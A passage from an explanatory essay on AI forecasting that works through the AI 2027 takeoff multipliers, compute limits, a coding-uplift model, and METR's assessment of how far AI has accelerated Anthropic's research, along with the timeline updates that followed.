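| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first published figure is lower than the formula's because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR. If an SC arrives in March 2027, their median dates are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. Their 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

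Each step is about five times as hard as the one before, but the multiplier is five times higher at the start of the second step than the first, and ten times higher again at the start of the third. In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. Like the 1996 argument, the forecast therefore depends on how fast the researchers improve compared with how fast the work gets harder.

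The estimates of human-only time are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. For the step from the SAR to the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have accumulated 10 years of research when AI first matched the median researcher at the company, and that people would need 5 more years to reach the SAR. That multiplies total effort by 1.5. The step to the SIAR is twice as large, so effort must grow by 1.5², or 2.25-fold, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If reaching the SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the step to the SIAR would take 60. Their 80% interval for reaching the SAR was 1 to 25 years, so the interval for the step to the SIAR runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

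FutureSearch's forecasters expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years and 1 year. But they still expected AI to complete both far faster than people could.

### Does computing power for experiments limit the multiplier?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and the forecast holds the supply of chips fixed. If the researchers become 30 times faster, each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Critics argue that the work would then stall while researchers waited for chips, and the multiplier would stay low.

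Kokotajlo and Lifland had already allowed for this limit when they estimated that researchers working 30 times faster would make progress 7 times as fast. In the poll behind that estimate, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would mean working at 0.6 times the usual pace. They lowered this to 0.4 for leading AI companies and extrapolated to a thirtieth:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.26.

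They give the result as 0.22, which looks like a slip. With 0.26, researchers working 30 times faster would make progress 7.7 times as fast, slightly more than the published 7. The input matters far more than the slip. The unadjusted 0.6 would give a factor of 14, and the lowest answer in the poll, 0.2, would give 2.8. If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, the factor would be 1, so faster thinking would not speed up progress.

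They got from 7 to 26 by adding more workers, raising everyone to the level of the best researcher and subtracting something for the lack of variety among copies. A survey of employees at leading companies, with similar adjustments, gave 24. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses about each way an SAR could help, gave 417, and they set it aside as too high. They calculated the SC's multiplier of 5 in the same way. Its largest component was a gain of 1.5 to 3 times from concentrating the company's chips on its most important project, which helps once coding no longer leaves those chips idle. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to think that 5 is too high.

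If the multiplier never rose above 25, the three steps would take about 5 years instead of the forecast 10 months. If it stayed at 5, they would take almost 24 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a company can get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. An AI that picks experiments twice as informative doubles progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. They give the same answer to Amdahl's law, which limits how fast a fixed set of tasks can be done but not how much those tasks achieve. They asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from research taste.

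This is a good reason to think computing power alone doesn't determine the pace of research, but it's weaker support for the high multipliers. To get from 25 to 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland squared the 3.25, which gives roughly 10. This assumes that taste can improve beyond the best people by as much as it varies among them, and then further. They say they see no sharply diminishing returns among top researchers, but their evidence is a few insiders' impressions and the salaries companies pay.

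Researchers who model this question often express the disagreement as a single number, r, which is how many times the value of AI's research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of its labour takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. This factor is the k of the speed explosion.

| Value of r | Source | Each doubling, compared with the last |
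|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 41% shorter |
| 2 | Davidson's best guess in 2022 | 29% shorter |
| 1.2 | Davidson's later estimate | 11% shorter |
| 1 | Dividing line | Equally long |
| 0.8 | Illustration | 19% longer |

Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Even if r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before efficiency had improved tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that r falls over time but expect it to stay well above 1 for longer. They think the usual estimates are too low because those estimates measure how much less computing power an existing ability needs. Better algorithms also produce abilities that the old ones could hardly have reached with any amount of computing power, just as no amount of study would let a chess champion beat the best chess programs. Davidson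 doubles r to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little, though they concede that such gains are harder to measure.

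## Can the speed-up that AI already gives developers be extrapolated to a date?

The progress multipliers in AI 2027 describe AI systems that didn't exist yet, so the forecasters had to guess them. But AI assistance already speeds up software engineers, and forecasters can track this speed-up factor, which they call coding uplift, as it grows. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate it to the level they expect of an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

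The AI Futures Project previously tied the AC to a time horizon. But nobody knows how long a horizon an AC needs, and perhaps no finite horizon is enough. The forecasters are much less uncertain about what uplift corresponds to an AC.

### The uplift model

The simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It has three inputs: today's uplift u, the doubling time D of u − 1, and the uplift U at which an AC arrives. The waiting time is

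t = D × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The gap factor is then 19/1 = 19, or 4.2 doublings, which take about 21 months. That puts the AC in May 2028.

The forecasters subtract 1 from uplift because an engineer who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so the remainder is what AI adds. When uplift rises from 1.1x to 1.2x, AI's contribution doubles, although uplift rises by only 9%. Extrapolating uplift without subtracting 1 would also give absurd results for the past. If uplift was 2x in August 2026 and doubled every 5 months, it was 1x in March 2026 and 0.5x in October 2025, which would mean AI was halving engineers' speed. The code for the original AI 2027 forecast contained the same kind of mistake.

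There is also some reason to expect exponential growth. Suppose AI does a share f of all coding work instantly and engineers do the rest at their usual speed. By Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so

u − 1 = f/(1 − f).

If f follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, as many gradual takeovers do, this ratio grows exponentially. In this simplified model, an uplift of 2x means that AI does half the coding, 4x means 75%, and 20x means 95%.

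The AI Futures Project's full model also uses a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but one that would level off above 100%. Otherwise engineers would always be better than AI at some important tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. The doubling time of u − 1 therefore shrinks as the AC approaches.

A reader of the August update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without human coders. The simplified picture supports the objection, because engineers still do 5% of the coding at 20x, and the work stops without them if that 5% is essential. How long AI takes to learn the last 5% depends on where the curve levels off. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, AI takes over the last coding task after about 23 months if the curve levels off at 105%, or about 34 months if it levels off at 101%. The two curves are almost identical at today's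 uplift, so we can't tell from current data which is right.

### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from Kokotajlo's medians and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Months until the AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 |
| u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The AC requires 32x | 25 |

The required uplift matters least. The full model gives 32x in the median case, but the forecasters lowered this to 20x because the model does not account for a company's ability to use AI even for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

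The starting point matters most when uplift is close to 1, because a small change in u is then a large proportional change in u − 1. Raising today's uplift from 1.04x to 1.2x brings the AC forward by almost a year, while the same increase from 4x to 4.16x brings it forward by 11 days. Forecasters therefore most need precise measurements when AI's effect is small, which is also when the effect is hardest to separate from noise.

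### Trials with developers

The low value of 1.04x comes from METR's trials. Experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides which ones they may do with AI, then compares the times. Developers were slower with early-2025 models than without AI. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says that newer models cause a material speed-up, and Kokotajlo takes the result of the follow-up trial to be 1.04x to 1.2x.

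METR no longer trusts this method. In its *uplift update* of the same month, METR (2026) explained that more developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others kept some of their work out of the study. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they record for one task includes time spent on others.

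These refusals can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's work 1.1 times faster and the other half twice as fast, so the work as a whole goes 1.42 times faster. If the developer keeps the second half out of the trial, METR measures 1.1x. In the uplift model, that error would make the predicted date of the AC about ten months later. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

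### What staff report

Surveys avoid the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, but they measure opinions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that the uplift is as large as Anthropic's staff report, because developers in METR's earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

The forecasters used two of Anthropic's surveys to estimate the growth rate. In September 2025, staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. Over those seven months, u − 1 rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each.

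The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from Anthropic's long-term trend. At that rate, 3.6 doublings take a little over a year, so they effectively assumed that a model this good would normally have come out in autumn 2026. This correction makes sense if Mythos was a lucky jump, but it makes the forecast too slow if Anthropic's progress has permanently sped up.

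The surveys are also hard to compare. The September respondents were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and presumably benefited more than most of their colleagues, so growth may have been faster than the surveys suggest. Replacing the median with a mean, on the other hand, makes growth look faster. For Claude Opus 4.6, Todd gives a median of 2x and an arithmetic mean of 2.5x, so using the mean raises u − 1 by half. A geometric mean usually raises it by less.

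Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. This is true if staff overstate u − 1 by the same factor each time. If they overstate their total speed by 20% each time, the true uplifts are 1.04x and 3.3x, and u − 1 has doubled almost six times. So even a constant bias can distort the trend when uplift starts close to 1. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

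METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR also ran its own survey, which METR (2026) calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, since a programmer may use AI to spend an hour building a tool that would have taken a week without it, but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of work among 349 technical workers, and warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the increase.

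*My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos Preview was announced in April, estimates the speed-up of research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x by the time of writing. If three months passed between the two, u − 1 was doubling about every five months, which matches Kokotajlo's figure. Both speed-ups are one observer's judgement, and if the second were 1.5x instead of 1.6x, the doubling time would be about nine months.

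### More code per engineer

Output is easier to count than speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2x for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone, if each line of code is as valuable as before and the code is no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

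The argument depends on how much of their time researchers spend coding. In one standard economic model, that share stays fixed, and total output grows in proportion to the amount of code raised to the power of the share. Eight times as much code then doubles the output of a researcher who spends a third of the time coding, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The same increase multiplies output by 2.8 for a researcher who spends half the time coding, and by 1.5 for one who spends a fifth.

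The assumption about the value of each line of code matters at least as much. AI makes it easy to write tests, scripts and one-off tools that engineers would once have skipped, and it may use more lines to do the same job. If each line were worth half as much as before, the increase would be fourfold, and the researcher who spends a third of the time coding would gain 1.6-fold.

### The forecasts of August 2026

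The full model dates the AC by combining estimates based on uplift, the time horizon and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters give uplift the most weight. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters extrapolate this relation and guess how much a company would earn when it has just built an AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
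|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they include each forecaster's own adjustments to the model. Lifland, for example, moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, because the model behind AI 2027 had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder while his own median was 2030.

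Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three with the same general picture of AI progress in mind. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

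### Faster engineers and faster AI progress

A company whose engineers code twice as fast doesn't improve its AI twice as fast. If coding takes up half of its researchers' time, doubling the speed of coding makes them 1.33 times as productive. Their experiments still need chips. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, researchers who work 30 times faster make only 7 times as much progress on algorithms, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.57. If the same exponent applies to small speed-ups, algorithms improve

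1.33^0.57 = 1.18 times as fast.

The timelines forecast attributes only half of AI progress to algorithms, so a 2x uplift in coding would make overall progress about 1.09 times as fast. That change would be hard to see in benchmark scores.

This is why the next piece of evidence surprised the forecasters. It measures AI progress directly, without asking engineers how much faster they feel.

### METR's study of Anthropic

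The estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

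The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

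A faster rise could have many causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training compute more quickly. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI had earlier traced an acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models, so a better training method can make scores rise faster without AI doing any of the research.

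Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

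In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole company. By the conversion above, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make overall AI progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is more than METR's entire estimate.

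### Has Anthropic's progress really doubled?

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x from Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section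 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

So METR and Anthropic differed little over the size of the speed-up. The more serious doubts concern the benchmark trend that both relied on.

Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer or another model can grade. METR cautions that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The baseline may also be too low, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had accelerated by a factor of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny, and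 different ways of analysing Anthropic's data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Whether the result is surprising depends on whether the acceleration is 1.9 or 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3x. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who closely follows AI's effect on AI research, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, so this would be at the top of his range.

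Anthropic may instead have made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. thezvi considers this a reasonable reading of the public models, with the jump at Mythos. A jump worth a year of ordinary progress and a doubling of the rate both produce two years' progress in one year. But a gap that needs 24 months of ordinary progress would take 24 more months to close after the jump, and only 12 at the doubled rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence against a single jump. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

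The study may also understate what comes next, because AI could take over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

### The update of 10 November

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is almost the same, 2^0.8 = 1.74. For the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4.

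They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast. For that, with the exponent of 0.57, researchers would have to work about 4.6 times as fast. If coding takes up half of their time, faster coding alone couldn't achieve this, since even instant coding would only double their output. Either AI already helps with much more than coding, or the estimate of 1.7x is too high.

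In the August model, the probability that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the three sets.

A forecaster can respond by distrusting the model or by distrusting the measurement. For illustration, suppose the prior probability was 4%, and METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report then raises the probability to

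0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

Even someone who completely trusted the August model should therefore have doubted the 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong, but reached no strong conclusion about why.

Their new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. In November, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their methods give different dates.

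| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth of uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |

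The forecasters get the earliest date by keeping the model's equations, running it with many combinations of inputs, and discarding every run that doesn't match METR's result. Because few runs match, the remaining ones have unusual inputs. In the typical remaining run, AI already chose experiments as well as a median researcher in September 2026, so it needed little further improvement to become an SAR.

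The forecasters found that adding a second observation moves the predicted arrival of the SAR later. If AI sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the runs with the fastest recent growth passed the first filter only by an accident of timing, and the remaining runs reach the SAR later. The date therefore depends on how much AI was already helping half a year earlier, which METR measured less well than the current speed-up.

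Research taste matters because an SAR needs it and an AC doesn't. The straight-line method assumes that taste keeps improving at its recent rate and that automation brings no further acceleration. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. It is unclear how far this carries over to choosing experiments in a real research programme, where results may take weeks.

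Extrapolating self-reported uplift gives the latest date. The forecasters think an exponential curve may underestimate its growth, but also that staff may exaggerate the uplift. The method based on automation levels relies on Anthropic's own classification of its work. All these methods use data from the same recent period, mostly from one company, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

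Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's *Notes* lists an earlier, simpler model that gave a much later date. Kwa derived it from the AI Futures Model in February 2026, before the new evidence on Anthropic's progress. It had only eight inputs and predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

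### Rescaling the calendar of AI 2027

Forecasters can also compare events with the AI 2027 scenario instead of using a growth model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It then lengthened the scenario's timeline to match.

The calculation counts from the scenario's publication in April 2025 and places the AC at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, the 21 months become 28 and the AC arrives in August 2027. At 90% it arrives in March 2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo used this as a further check and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it.

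Because the forecasters wrote the scenario in advance, they can't adjust its predictions to fit what happened, but they can still choose which ones to count. In August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and they left out the one about the largest Chinese AI company's computing budget because they had too little data. Some predictions don't fit on a scale of speed. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign that this had happened.

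A single pace also doesn't show how much the measures differ. In August, AI's effect on software research was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its size at the start of the scenario. This measure matters most for the dates still to come, because the scenario's later events happen quickly only if AI speeds up research.

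By November, Lifland and colleagues put the same measure, at a speed-up of 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario. That means 24 months of the scenario's progress had taken 19 months. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, the AC would arrive in August 2026. Yet METR found in October that AI still advanced Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions.
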